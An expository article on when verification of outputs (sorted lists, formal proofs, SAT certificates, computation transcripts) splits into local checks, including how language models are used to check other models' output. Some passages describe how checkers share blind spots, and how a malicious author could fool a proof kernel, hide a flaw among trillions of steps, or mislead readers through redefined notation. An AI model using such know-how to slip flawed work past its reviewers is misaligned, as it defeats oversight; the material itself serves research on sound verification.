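# Checking in pieces: when verification splits into local steps and when it does not

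## What does it mean to check something in pieces?

Verification means deciding whether an output is what it should be, whether that output is a mathematical proof, a computer program, a summary, an essay or a plan. A checker can go through some outputs one piece at a time without considering the whole, but others seem to need someone who takes in the whole output and gives one verdict. Mathematicians and auditors have long dealt with this difference. It matters more now that developers use large language models (AI systems trained on text, like those behind chatbots) to check the output of other language models, which is often more than any person could read.

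### The sorted list

*Testing Sortedness*, a lecture outline from the University of Pennsylvania, gives the obvious procedure for checking whether a list of numbers is in ascending order, which is to go through the list once and compare each entry with the next. A list of n entries has n − 1 adjacent pairs, and it is in order exactly when the left entry of every pair is no larger than the right. Each comparison involves only two numbers, so someone who saw only the 40th and 41st entries of a list of a thousand could do their share of the checking without knowing the other 998.

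This example illustrates most of the subject's basic terms. Being in order is a *global property*, a property of the whole output. Each comparison is a *local check*, which reads only a small part of the output, plus at most a short stated context. Dividing the question into n − 1 smaller ones is a *decomposition*. An *assembly rule* combines the small verdicts into a verdict on the whole. The rule here, as is usually the case, is to accept the output if every part passes.

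The remaining term, *interface*, is easiest to see when the parts are larger. Suppose ten people each check a hundred of the thousand entries. All ten can truthfully report that their block is in order even if the whole list is not, because nobody compared the last entry of one block with the first entry of the next. If each person also writes down the first and last entries of her block, somebody can compare them across the nine boundaries. That written record is an interface, a statement of what one part assumes from the others and guarantees to them. When the parts are adjacent pairs, the interface is easy to miss because neighbouring checks share an entry.

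The scheme relies on the fact that if a number a is no larger than b, and b is no larger than c, then a is no larger than c. Not every relation has this property. Edgington (1995) gives two examples in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. If Mary got a higher mark than John, and John got a higher mark than Sue, then Mary must have got a higher mark than Sue. But Mary can beat John at tennis, John can beat Sue, and Sue can beat Mary. If a hundred tennis players stand in a line and each has beaten the next, every adjacent check passes, but we can't infer whether the first player has beaten the last.

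It also matters which global property the checks establish. Comparing neighbours only tests whether the output is in order, so a broken sorting program that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever the input would pass. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) therefore gives fast tests for both whether a sorting program's output is in order and whether it contains the numbers that went in.

Computer scientists have formalized checking in pieces for graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. *Decreasing verification radius in local certification* (2024) describes a model in which a verifier examines the part of the graph within a fixed radius of each point and accepts or rejects it. The graph passes only if the verifier accepts at every point. Each point may also carry a *certificate*, which is extra evidence supplied with the output so that local checks suffice. A sorted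 list needs no certificate, which is part of why it is a simple example.

### Four things that vary

Decompositions differ first in how many checks there are and how much each check reads. Usually, the more each check reads, the fewer checks there are. The extremes run from checks that each read two entries to a single check that reads everything. That single check gives a *holistic judgment*, a verdict on the whole that is not computed from verdicts on its parts.

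An exact answer requires checking every adjacent pair because, as the University of Pennsylvania outline points out, a list may be in order everywhere except at one pair, and that pair may be anywhere. Sampling can give a weaker answer, but only if the sample is chosen carefully. *Lecture 13* (Rubinfeld and Tam, 2024), from a course on very fast algorithms, gives the example of a list that runs from 1 up to some number and then starts again from 1. If it runs from 1 to 500 twice, only one of the 999 adjacent pairs is out of order, so ten random pairs will include it about 1% of the time, yet about half the entries must be deleted to leave an ordered list. Comparing entries that are far apart catches this list but does badly on 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, where every fault is between close neighbours.

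The test that works picks a random entry and looks up its value by binary search, which reads the middle entry, drops the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats. If the search does not end at the entry it started from, the list fails. One search of a million entries reads about twenty of them. A modest number of successful searches shows, with high probability, that the list is *close* to sorted, meaning that deleting a small fraction of entries would leave it in order. Ergün and colleagues, who have the same test, acknowledge that it gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for much less work. A single misplaced entry will usually go undetected. That may be fine for a product catalogue, but knowing that nearly all steps are valid is not enough for a proof, where one bad step can invalidate the conclusion.

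Checks also differ in whether people can carry them out independently. A thousand people could compare a thousand adjacent pairs at the same moment. Binary search does not allow this, because the second place to look depends on what the first look turned up. (This is independence of *work*. Independence of *errors*, meaning that one check's mistakes are unrelated to another's, is a separate matter and causes most of the trouble below.)

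Finally, somebody has to decide how to split an argument in prose, which doesn't come divided into items as a list does. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, assume that the definition of a step is given in advance and call finding good decompositions an open question. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has an AI checker go through a written proof step by step and lets it break up any step that contains several leaps. The author of the output could also choose the split, which is convenient but lets an author with something to hide decide where each step begins and ends.

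### Local is not the same as cheap

People often run together "we can check this in pieces" and "this is easy to check". Four cases pull them apart.

A list of twenty numbers can be checked locally and quickly. An enormously long machine-made proof can also be checked locally, but this takes a long time because there may be billions of lines, even if each takes only an instant. The Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues use, shows how fast the number of steps can grow. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Each move is easy to check if the record shows where the disks stood. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. For the 64 disks in the puzzle's legend, checking one move per second would take about 585 billion years.

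Tasting a soup checks the whole pot with little effort. Although a spoonful is a small part of the soup, it contains every ingredient in proportion if the soup is well stirred, so the taster can judge how the ingredients go together. Having one person approve the salt and another approve the lemon is not enough, because neither has judged the combination.

A national strategy has to be judged as a whole, which takes a lot of work, possibly years of it. For example, the energy plan may be sensible given the trade plan, and the trade plan may be sensible given an alliance that the energy plan will wreck.

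Local checking is mostly useful for dividing the work among checkers and locating any fault. It need not reduce the total work.

### Accept if every part passes

A check can raise a *false alarm* by rejecting a sound part, or make a *missed error* by accepting a flawed one. Under the rule "accept if every part passes", these two mistakes behave very differently as the output grows.

Suppose an output has 200 parts, all of them sound, and each check independently has a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm. The output passes only if none of the 200 checks raises one. The chance of that is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the checker wrongly rejects nearly two-thirds of such outputs.

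If a sound output is to pass all m checks with probability q, the false-alarm rate per check must be no higher than 1 − q^(1/m). *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) derives this limit for a related problem, in which a solver explores a tree of options and decides at each fork whether to abandon the branch. For a 90% chance of passing, the limit is about one false alarm in 1,900 checks when the output has 200 parts, and one in 19,000 when it has 2,000. The tolerable rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of checks, and the drop from passing nearly all sound outputs to passing almost none also gets steeper as checks are added. In the solver's case, false alarms are the more serious mistake because they can discard the only route to a solution, while a missed dead end only wastes time. When someone is verifying a finished output, a missed error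 is more serious because it lets a bad output through, while a false alarm wastes a good piece of work.

The chance of missing a given error, by contrast, does not depend on the output's length. If one part is flawed and a check misses it 10% of the time, the flaw gets through 10% of the time, whether the output has 20 parts or 2,000. Repeating the check lowers this chance quickly. Three independent checks of that part would all miss the flaw 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

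But nobody knows beforehand which part is flawed, so all 200 parts get three checks, which gives 600 chances for a false alarm. A sound output then passes about 5% of the time. The rule for combining the repeated checks therefore matters a great deal. The following figures use the same two error rates and assume independence.

| Procedure for each of the 200 parts | Sound output passes | Checks of one flawed part miss it |
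|---|---|---|
| One check | 37% | 10% |
| Three checks, reject on any alarm | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three checks, majority decides | 98.5% | 2.8% |
| One check, then a second look at any alarm; reject only if both reject | 99.5% | 19% |

Both of the lopsided procedures are in use. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) pools eight runs of a checker and counts a flagged step in any run against the proof. Sun instead has the system check each flagged step again, reopening the step unless it can confirm that the flaw is a real mathematical error. Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, under the strict rule that a proof passes only if every step does. All ten invalid proofs failed, but so did three of the eleven valid ones. One of those three relied on an extra property that specialists take for granted in a certain kind of group, which the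 proof did not state and the checker would not assume. That false alarm came from a gap in the interface, and more checks by the same checker would probably not have fixed it. Twenty-one proofs are too few to estimate error rates, but the strict rule does seem to err towards rejecting valid proofs, as the arithmetic predicts.

The same arithmetic applies to *doing* a long task in steps. Meyerson and colleagues note that a system with a 1% error rate per step can expect to fail after about a hundred steps, far too soon for a task of a million. To fix this, they sample several answers to each step until one answer leads by k votes. If a single sample is right with probability p and all wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For the twenty-disk puzzle with p = 99%, a lead of three votes gives roughly a one-in-three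 chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Their system completed the puzzle with zero errors using this kind of voting.

### When the checkers share a blind spot

All these improvements come from multiplying small probabilities together, which is valid only if the errors are independent. The three checks described earlier each miss a flaw 10% of the time. If they all miss the same flaws, together they catch no more than one check would, and a flaw gets through 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

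A partial overlap is nearly as harmful. Suppose half of that 10% comes from a type of flaw that none of the three can see, and the rest is bad luck that varies from check to check. Then all three miss the flaw about 5% of the time, which is fifty times the rate you get by multiplying their individual miss rates, and adding a thousand more checkers of the same kind would not bring it below 5%.

Language models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

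Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models judging which of two responses was better. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of three leading models from three rival companies was equivalent to only about 1.4. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges.

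That same panel of three still had the best majority verdicts of any panel on the main test set, at 93%, so correlated judges can still judge well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. These numbers also come from choosing between two responses, which is a different task from finding a flawed step in a proof, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

Changing the type of checker, the natural remedy, may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that errors were correlated across the two types. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Shared training, over-literal reading by every judge, or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed might explain this, but the data could not separate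 these causes.

### Adding up doubt

One way to reason about many parts requires no assumption about independence, but it gives a weaker result, and sometimes none.

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume considered a merchant's accounts. One can reduce the longest sum to additions of two numbers, each of which looks certain. If each were certain, the total would be too, "unless the whole can be different from all its parts". But nobody has full confidence in the total of a long account, so Hume concluded that the single additions are never quite certain either.

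Edgington gives the exact version. If the doubt about a statement is one minus its probability, then the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises from which it follows. This is the *union bound*. A conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true together, so the proof only has to limit how improbable that can be. Two statements with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 can be represented by broken matches of those lengths, lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The lengths add up to 1.7, so the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap represents both statements being true, so the doubt about the pair is at most 0.3, which is the sum of the separate doubts, 0.1 and 0.2. The argument extends to any number of premises by treating the pair as a single statement, adding a third, and repeating.

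This bound is reassuring for short arguments. If two premises are each 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable. But with 100 such premises, the 1% doubts add up to 100%, so the bound guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least zero, which is true of any claim.

The risk of a false conclusion is often smaller than the bound allows. If the hundred premises were independent, for example, they would all be true about 37% of the time. But a lottery shows that the worst case can occur. Suppose a hundred tickets are sold and one winner is drawn. "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99% probable, and so is the same claim about each of the others. Together, the hundred claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), which credits the theorem to Patrick Suppes, states more generally that some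 assignment of probabilities reaches the bound exactly whenever the premises are consistent and every one of them is necessary to the argument.

That condition also gives a lower limit on the conclusion's doubt when some premises are not essential. A premise that the conclusion does not need drops out of the sum, and if either of two premises would be enough without the other, each counts only half. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's worked example, adding the doubts of all four premises gives a limit of 9/11. Dropping the unneeded premise lowers it to 5/11, and counting the two interchangeable ones at half weight lowers it to 3/11. The number of premises matters less than the total of their doubts. Hume also argued that belief must perish if one keeps finding new grounds to doubt one's own judgment, because nothing finite survives endless reduction. The arithmetic is wrong, since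 doubts of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on forever add up to less than 1.2%.

We can use the bound to set how much doubt to allow for each part. To have at most 1% doubt about an output of 200 parts, we can allow 0.005% per part, even if errors in different parts are correlated. But the bound doesn't help when several checkers look at the same part. To get the doubt about that part down to 0.005%, we still need to know how often they miss the same errors. Even 1% doubt per part leaves room for a long argument to be wrong, and someone could deliberately exploit that. Computer proof checkers avoid this problem by making the doubt about each step so small that the total stays very small even over millions of steps.

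## Why can a formal proof be checked one line at a time?

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. Each line names the rule that produced it and the earlier lines the rule used. Here is a short example in ordinary words.

| Line | Statement | Rule and lines cited | Assumptions in force | Earlier lines the checker ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the river floods, the bridge closes | Premise | 1 | – |
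| 2 | If the bridge closes, the school closes | Premise | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | The river floods | Supposition | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | The bridge closes | "If A then B" and A give B; from 1 and 3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 5 | The school closes | The same rule; from 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | If the river floods, the school closes | Turn a supposition into an "if"; from 3 and 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 |

At line 5 the checker reads lines 2 and 4. By comparing symbols, it confirms that line 2 has the form "if A then B", that line 4 is A and that line 5 is B. It also confirms that line 5's assumptions are those of lines 2 and 4 combined. It doesn't look at how line 4 was derived, and the check doesn't depend on what "bridge" means. At line 6 it reads lines 3 and 5, and confirms that line 6 has the form "if line 3, then line 5" and that its assumptions are those of line 5 with line 3 removed.

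The list of assumptions is an interface that lets a checker at line 5 see whether the school closes outright or only if the river floods, without tracing the proof back. If an author stops at line 5 and concludes that the school closes outright, the checker can see the mistake because assumption 3 is still listed.

These checks are enough because each line claims that its statement follows from the assumptions listed beside it, and the rules produce only true claims from true claims. If any line were wrong, there would be a first wrong line. A sound rule would have produced that line from correct ones, which is impossible. Steps can be chained this way because "follows from" is transitive, like "no larger than". Chaining would fail for "beat at tennis", since A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

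### The kernel

People write long formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light, which fill in routine steps and check the result. These programs are large, with plenty of room for bugs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that most of the bugs can't produce a false theorem, because a small, carefully written part called the *kernel* checks every step against the rules of the logic. If faulty automation builds an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules of inference and three axioms, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) puts it at a few hundred lines of code. The older prover NQTHM was less compact. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) repeats J Moore's remark that a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs than NQTHM's code, because the code was for a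 long time longer than all the proofs it had checked.

One of two ways to ensure that nothing bypasses the kernel is to make "theorem" a data type that only the rules of inference can produce. Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner's group built in the 1970s, did this. Users can write search programs of any complexity, and a bad one may fail to find a proof, but it can produce a theorem only through those rules. The system could also discard each proof step after performing it, which mattered at the time because large proofs "tended to clog up the working space", according to the 1979 preface quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012).

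The drawback of such a system, as Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, is that it produces no certificate for a sceptic to recheck, so one has to trust the kernel that ran. The alternative is N. G. de Bruijn's criterion, which requires the system to write out the complete proof in a form that a small independent program can check. Lean does this. It translates what the user writes into the kernel's very simple language, and external checkers can then replay everything from scratch, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large open collaboration, describes.

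The same small program, called the kernel, checks every line of a formal proof, so doubts about the lines don't add up as independent doubts would. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the kernel's code is correct. A second judge is useless if it makes the same errors as the first, but here the shared source of error is the reason a long proof can be almost as trustworthy as a short one. The long proof is slightly less trustworthy because it has more chances to trigger any bug in the kernel.

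That one doubt is real. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found a bug in Lean's kernel that, according to the release note from Lean (2026), let a malicious program prove any theorem, including false ones. Kumar used it to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof, and that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs of this kind. The proof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Multiplying the two checkers' small error rates works for accidental errors, but a second checker protects much less against an author who can study both and look for something that gets past each of them. Each extra kernel still gives such an author one more checker to fool. Lean's developers want more independent kernels,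 and in slides from Lean (2026) they invite anyone to submit one, since a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

### Using a lemma without reading its proof

Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, later proofs can cite it by name. The kernel checks each citation against the lemma's statement, including its conditions, without rechecking the lemma's proof, which may run to thousands of lines. The error to guard against is using a lemma for more than it states. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* gives an example from a written solution to an olympiad problem. One lemma showed that a certain set cannot contain both a number d and its negative. A later step used the lemma as if it showed that all the nonzero members have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set might contain 1 and −2. A kernel would have rejected that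 citation because the two statements differ.

Because a formal proof can be checked one line at a time, strangers can work on it together. A *blueprint* is a proof in ordinary language, cut into short lemmas, with a formal statement for each and a graph of which lemma uses which. Lean accepts the placeholder "sorry" for a missing proof, so a team can check that the main theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. Volunteers then fill the gaps in any order. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that any formal proof of a lemma advances the project, no matter who produced it, where or how. In his project, each lemma had a seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, in both the written and the formal text, so that people could still find it after the numbering changed.

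*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports a project in which an AI model produced the proofs and no human reviewed any of them. The humans only had to check whether each proof had passed and whether its statement was the intended one.

### What no single line settles

Suppose one volunteer proves lemma A using lemma B, and another proves B using A. Each proof passes if its checker takes the other lemma as given, but together they establish neither lemma, and reading either proof alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Formal systems prevent this by ordering the steps. A line in a derivation may cite only lines with smaller numbers, and a proof assistant makes a lemma available only after its kernel has checked the proof, so whichever of A and B came first couldn't cite the other. Circularity is a property of the whole proof, but this ordering lets a checker rule it out by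 confirming at each citation that the cited result comes earlier.

Inside the kernel, each name also refers to one definition that nobody can change later, but the notation shown on the screen can be given a new meaning. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows that a single line of Lean can make the plus sign stand for multiplication of natural numbers. Lean then accepts a theorem that it displays as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel made no mistake, because it checked 1 × 0 = 0, but the standard tools give no warning, and a reader who trusts the display will believe something false.

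A human reader still has to check that the stated theorem is the intended one. Naskrecki, in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, calls this the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. A theorem that begins "let n be a whole number greater than 5 and less than 3" can end in any conclusion, and the kernel will accept it, because no such n exists to make it false. Rute (2025) warns about conditions like this being slipped in before a theorem. He also warns about added axioms, and he thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

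The part a person still has to read is often short, but it can include more than the theorem. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) lists what a reader of one Lean proof has to take on trust: the kernel, the axioms (including two results from the literature that the proof assumes), the compiler and interpreter that ran 25 small programs outside the kernel, and the statement of the main theorem, which depends on four short definitions.

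### Steps that depend on every clause present

In the proofs above, adding premises never invalidates a step, so a valid step stays valid whatever else the proof contains. Some machine-generated proofs lack this property.

A SAT solver takes a set of *clauses*, each a list of alternatives such as "x or not y", and looks for a way to make all of them true at once. Engineers use such programs to check hardware and software, where "there is no way" can mean that a design has no fault of a certain kind. A bug in the solver could make that answer wrong, so solvers also print a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a tiny example with four clauses:

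1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof adds two more clauses. Clause 5 is "x". To check it, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. Clause 6 is the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. It records the contradiction, because clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and those values make clause 4 false.

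DRAT, for years the standard format, lists only the new clauses, so the checker has to search for the old ones that produce each contradiction. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) note in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* that checking a single line may require thousands of forced values. Their format, LRAT, adds hints that list the clauses needed. The hint for clause 5 is "1, 2" and the hint for clause 6 is "5, 3, 4", so the checker reads those clauses in that order and doesn't have to search.

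But DRAT also permits a step called RAT (short for "resolution asymmetric tautology"), which can add a clause that does *not* follow from the others. The step is valid as long as the clauses, if they could all be true together before, still can be afterwards. For example, suppose the only clause is "a or b", and a proof line adds the clause "x", where x is a new variable. Nothing implies x, but adding it is harmless because x can always be set to true. If the set also contained the clause "not x", adding "x" would create a contradiction. The validity of the same proof line therefore depends on a clause that does not appear in it.

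The general test picks one alternative in the new clause, say x, as the *pivot*. For every old clause that contains "not x", the checker removes "not x", joins what is left to the new clause, and shows by the forcing method above that the joined clause follows from the old clauses. Suppose every joined clause passes, and take any assignment that satisfies the old clauses but not the new one. Switching x to true satisfies the new clause. It can't break an old clause containing "not x", because the joined clause was true while the new clause was false, so another alternative in that old clause was already true.

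Cruz-Filipe and colleagues work through a case with eight clauses, in which a line adds a one-variable clause and three existing clauses, numbers 2, 5 and 7, contain its negation. The LRAT line lists all three and gives two hints for each, so each of the three small arguments can be checked locally. But to confirm that no other clause contains the negation, their checker goes through every clause present, and to know which clauses are present it must have followed every addition and deletion up to that point. Deletion always leaves a satisfiable set satisfiable, so it needs no justification, but it can make a later RAT step valid by removing the clause that would have made the step fail.

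An ordinary, unverified program produces the hints. They don't need to be trusted, because a wrong hint can make the checker reject a good proof but can't make it accept a bad one. The hints also save a lot of checking time. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than finding it with the solver CaDiCaL.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues also describe how to cut a very large proof into parts and check them in parallel. Someone first applies all the steps without verifying them, to find which clauses are present at each cut. Each checker then starts from the set of clauses at one cut and verifies the steps up to the next. The interface between two parts is the whole set of clauses at the cut, whereas the interface between two blocks of a sorted list is a pair of numbers.

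### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with a great deal of computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years and then gave up. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led them, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was sound. They had examined many specific assertions and found them "essentially correct in every case", according to a description that Hales and colleagues quote. Henry Cohn, a journal editor quoted in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017), said the referees did not have the time or energy to verify everything.

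Most papers get less scrutiny than that. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro collects evidence that referees usually don't check every line and that mathematicians accept proofs with mistakes experts could repair. Even with the extra scrutiny, the referees couldn't completely certify Hales's proof, and it appeared in full only in 2006, without that certification. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally. A large international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years.

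The mathematics already went from the whole to the local. It divides space into cells fitted to the packing, which reduces a claim about infinitely many balls to a claim about one ball and its near neighbours. Any counterexample would then yield a graph, a drawing of points and lines, that meets a long list of conditions. Hales called such graphs "tame". The formal proof had four parts:

- The text, some 300 pages of ordinary mathematical argument, shows that the conjecture holds if the calculations come out as claimed.
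- Nearly a thousand inequalities supply the numerical facts that the text relies on. The team split them into more than 23,000 smaller ones, which took about 5,000 processor-hours to verify.
- An enumeration lists 18,762 tame graphs, with a proof that the list is complete.
- A further 43,078 calculations, known as linear programs, rule out every graph on the list.

A single run of HOL Light combined the text and the linear programs into a theorem that the Kepler conjecture is true if the inequalities hold and the list of graphs is complete. The rest of the work had to prove those two assumptions.

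The team proved the inequalities in many separate runs in parallel. HOL Light follows the LCF design, so a theorem exists only in the run that proved it. The team therefore built a modified version that accepts theorems from other runs. It compares digital fingerprints that cover both the theorem and the full history of its definitions, types and axioms, back to the kernel, because theorems with the same wording could rest on different definitions in different runs. It then combines the pieces into one theorem, which it could not produce if a piece were missing.

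Joining the enumeration to the rest of the proof was harder, because Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had done it in Isabelle. No available tool could translate their proof into HOL Light, so the team translated only the statement by hand and assumed it there. Hales calls this hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The two parts also defined "planar" differently. In the enumeration, a graph was planar if a certain drawing procedure could produce it, while the rest of the project used a formula relating the numbers of points, lines and faces. Someone had to prove how the two definitions were related before the parts could be combined.

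Formalizing the proof revealed hundreds of small errors and one significant error in the hardest estimate of the original text. It also exposed a bug in the old enumeration program, which had caused no errors in 1998 but had left two graphs out of an early draft of the new proof. The referees' broad confidence was justified, but they were right not to certify every part. Hales and colleagues note that they verified a rewritten proof, so they can't vouch for every line of the original.

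Because there was no certificate, the team also had HOL Light record its steps for the main part, and a different system, HOL Zero, replayed them. People still had to read the statement, which says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. The statement doesn't mention density, so a reader has to see that dividing the count by r³ gives roughly the share of the sphere that the balls fill. The bound then becomes π/√18, which is about 0.74, plus c/r, which shrinks to zero as the sphere grows. To help with the definitions, Hales and colleagues proved another theorem, which shows that the square root, π, distance and the other ingredients have the familiar properties mathematicians expect.

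## Can any claim be made checkable in pieces by adding evidence?

A formal proof is easy to check in pieces because its author has written the reason for each line. Most outputs come without reasons, and some can't be verified by small checks until someone supplies more evidence. For example, a sorting program's output must be in order, which we can check by comparing neighbouring items, but it must also contain exactly the items that went in, which small checks alone can't confirm.

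Suppose the input is 30, 10, 20, 10 and a faulty sorting program prints 10, 20, 20, 30. It has lost a 10 and doubled the 20. This is easy to see with four entries, but in a list of a million, a checker who reads only a few entries of each list can't see it. Every value she reads in the output may also be in the input, and she can't tell whether it occurs the same number of times in both without reading the other entries. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, note that checking without help whether the two lists contain the same entries is essentially as hard as sorting.

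### Two maps

The program can help by printing a map that shows which input position each output item came from. This takes little extra work, because the program only has to keep the position numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on beside the data and swap two numbers whenever it swaps their items. A checker can then take any output position, look up its input position in the map and confirm that both hold the same value.

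That catches invented values but not duplicates, because both 20s in the faulty output can point to the single 20 in the input. Namjoshi and Zuck's checker ticks off each input position when an output value points to it, and rejects the output if that position is already ticked. The method is fast but not local, because each person needs the record of all the ticks so far to check her share.

A second map, from input positions back to output positions, makes the sheet unnecessary. At each output position, the checker follows the first map to an input position, confirms that the two values match, and then confirms that the second map leads back to the output position where she started. Here is the faulty output again, with the best maps its author could supply.

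| Output position | Value | First map leads to input position | Value there | Second map leads back to | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 | passes |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 2 | passes |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 2 | fails |
| 4 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 4 | passes |

The second map has only one entry for input position 3. It can lead back to output position 2 or to output position 3, but not to both, so one of the two checks must fail. The same goes for any two output positions that share a source. If every check passes, the n output positions therefore point to n different input positions. The input has only n positions, so the output uses each of them exactly once and is a rearrangement of the input. (If the lengths of the lists are in doubt, the checker also makes the round trip from every input position, which shows that nothing was left out.)

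Nobody has to trust the maps, because wrong maps, like wrong hints in a SAT proof, can make the checker reject a correct output but can't make it accept a bad one. The certificate depends only on the definition of sorting, so one small checker works for every sorting program, much as one kernel checks every proof.

A compiler translates code into a form machines can run. Namjoshi and Zuck report that proving one 1,000-line compiler transformation correct for all inputs took about 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. Making a transformation of the same kind print a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The certificate covers only the run that produced it, but often that is the only run the user cares about.

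### The transcript of a computation

The two maps work only for sorting. The proof of the Cook-Levin theorem uses a more general kind of evidence, the full transcript of a computation.

Their model of a computer is the Turing machine, a row of cells with a head that stands on one cell at a time. At each step the head reads its cell, may change the symbol there, may change its internal state, and moves at most one cell left or right. This simple machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

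Changing any single entry in a row of 0s and 1s changes whether the number of 1s is even, so a checker who skips even one entry cannot tell whether the number is even. A machine can find the answer by moving right along the row and switching between the states "even" and "odd" at each 1. Its transcript for the row 1, 0, 1 is a table called a *tableau*, which has one line per moment and shows the state in brackets at the head's position.

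| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (even) | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (odd) | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (odd) | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blank (even) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blank (yes) |

The head moves at most one cell per step, so each entry depends only on the entry directly above it and that entry's two neighbours. To check cell 3 at time 2, the checker reads cells 2, 3 and 4 at time 1. The head was on cell 2, reading a 0 in the state "odd". Under the machine's rules, the head then moves right and the state stays "odd", so the new entry must be "1 (odd)", which matches the entry recorded there.

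If the first row of the transcript shows the real input and every entry agrees with the three above it, then no row can be the first wrong one, as with the lines of a formal proof. The whole transcript is therefore correct, and its last row gives the true answer. This works for anything a program can compute, including a proof kernel's run on a long proof. Local checks can establish evenness when the row of digits comes with its transcript, but not from the digits alone. Whether checks can be local therefore depends on the evidence supplied as well as on the question.

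Cook and Levin wrote the rule for each small window of the tableau as clauses of the kind a SAT solver handles. All the clauses can be true together exactly when some certificate would make the checking program answer "yes." This works for every problem in the class *NP*, the problems where a "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

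A million-step computation may use a million cells, so its transcript can have a trillion entries. Someone who wants a false answer can alter one entry and continue correctly from there, so that exactly one check in the trillion fails. A lone checker who samples at random will almost certainly miss it. Two opponents who disagree about the result can narrow their dispute to that entry, and some forms of debate between AI systems are based on this idea.

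### Reading a few bits of a proof

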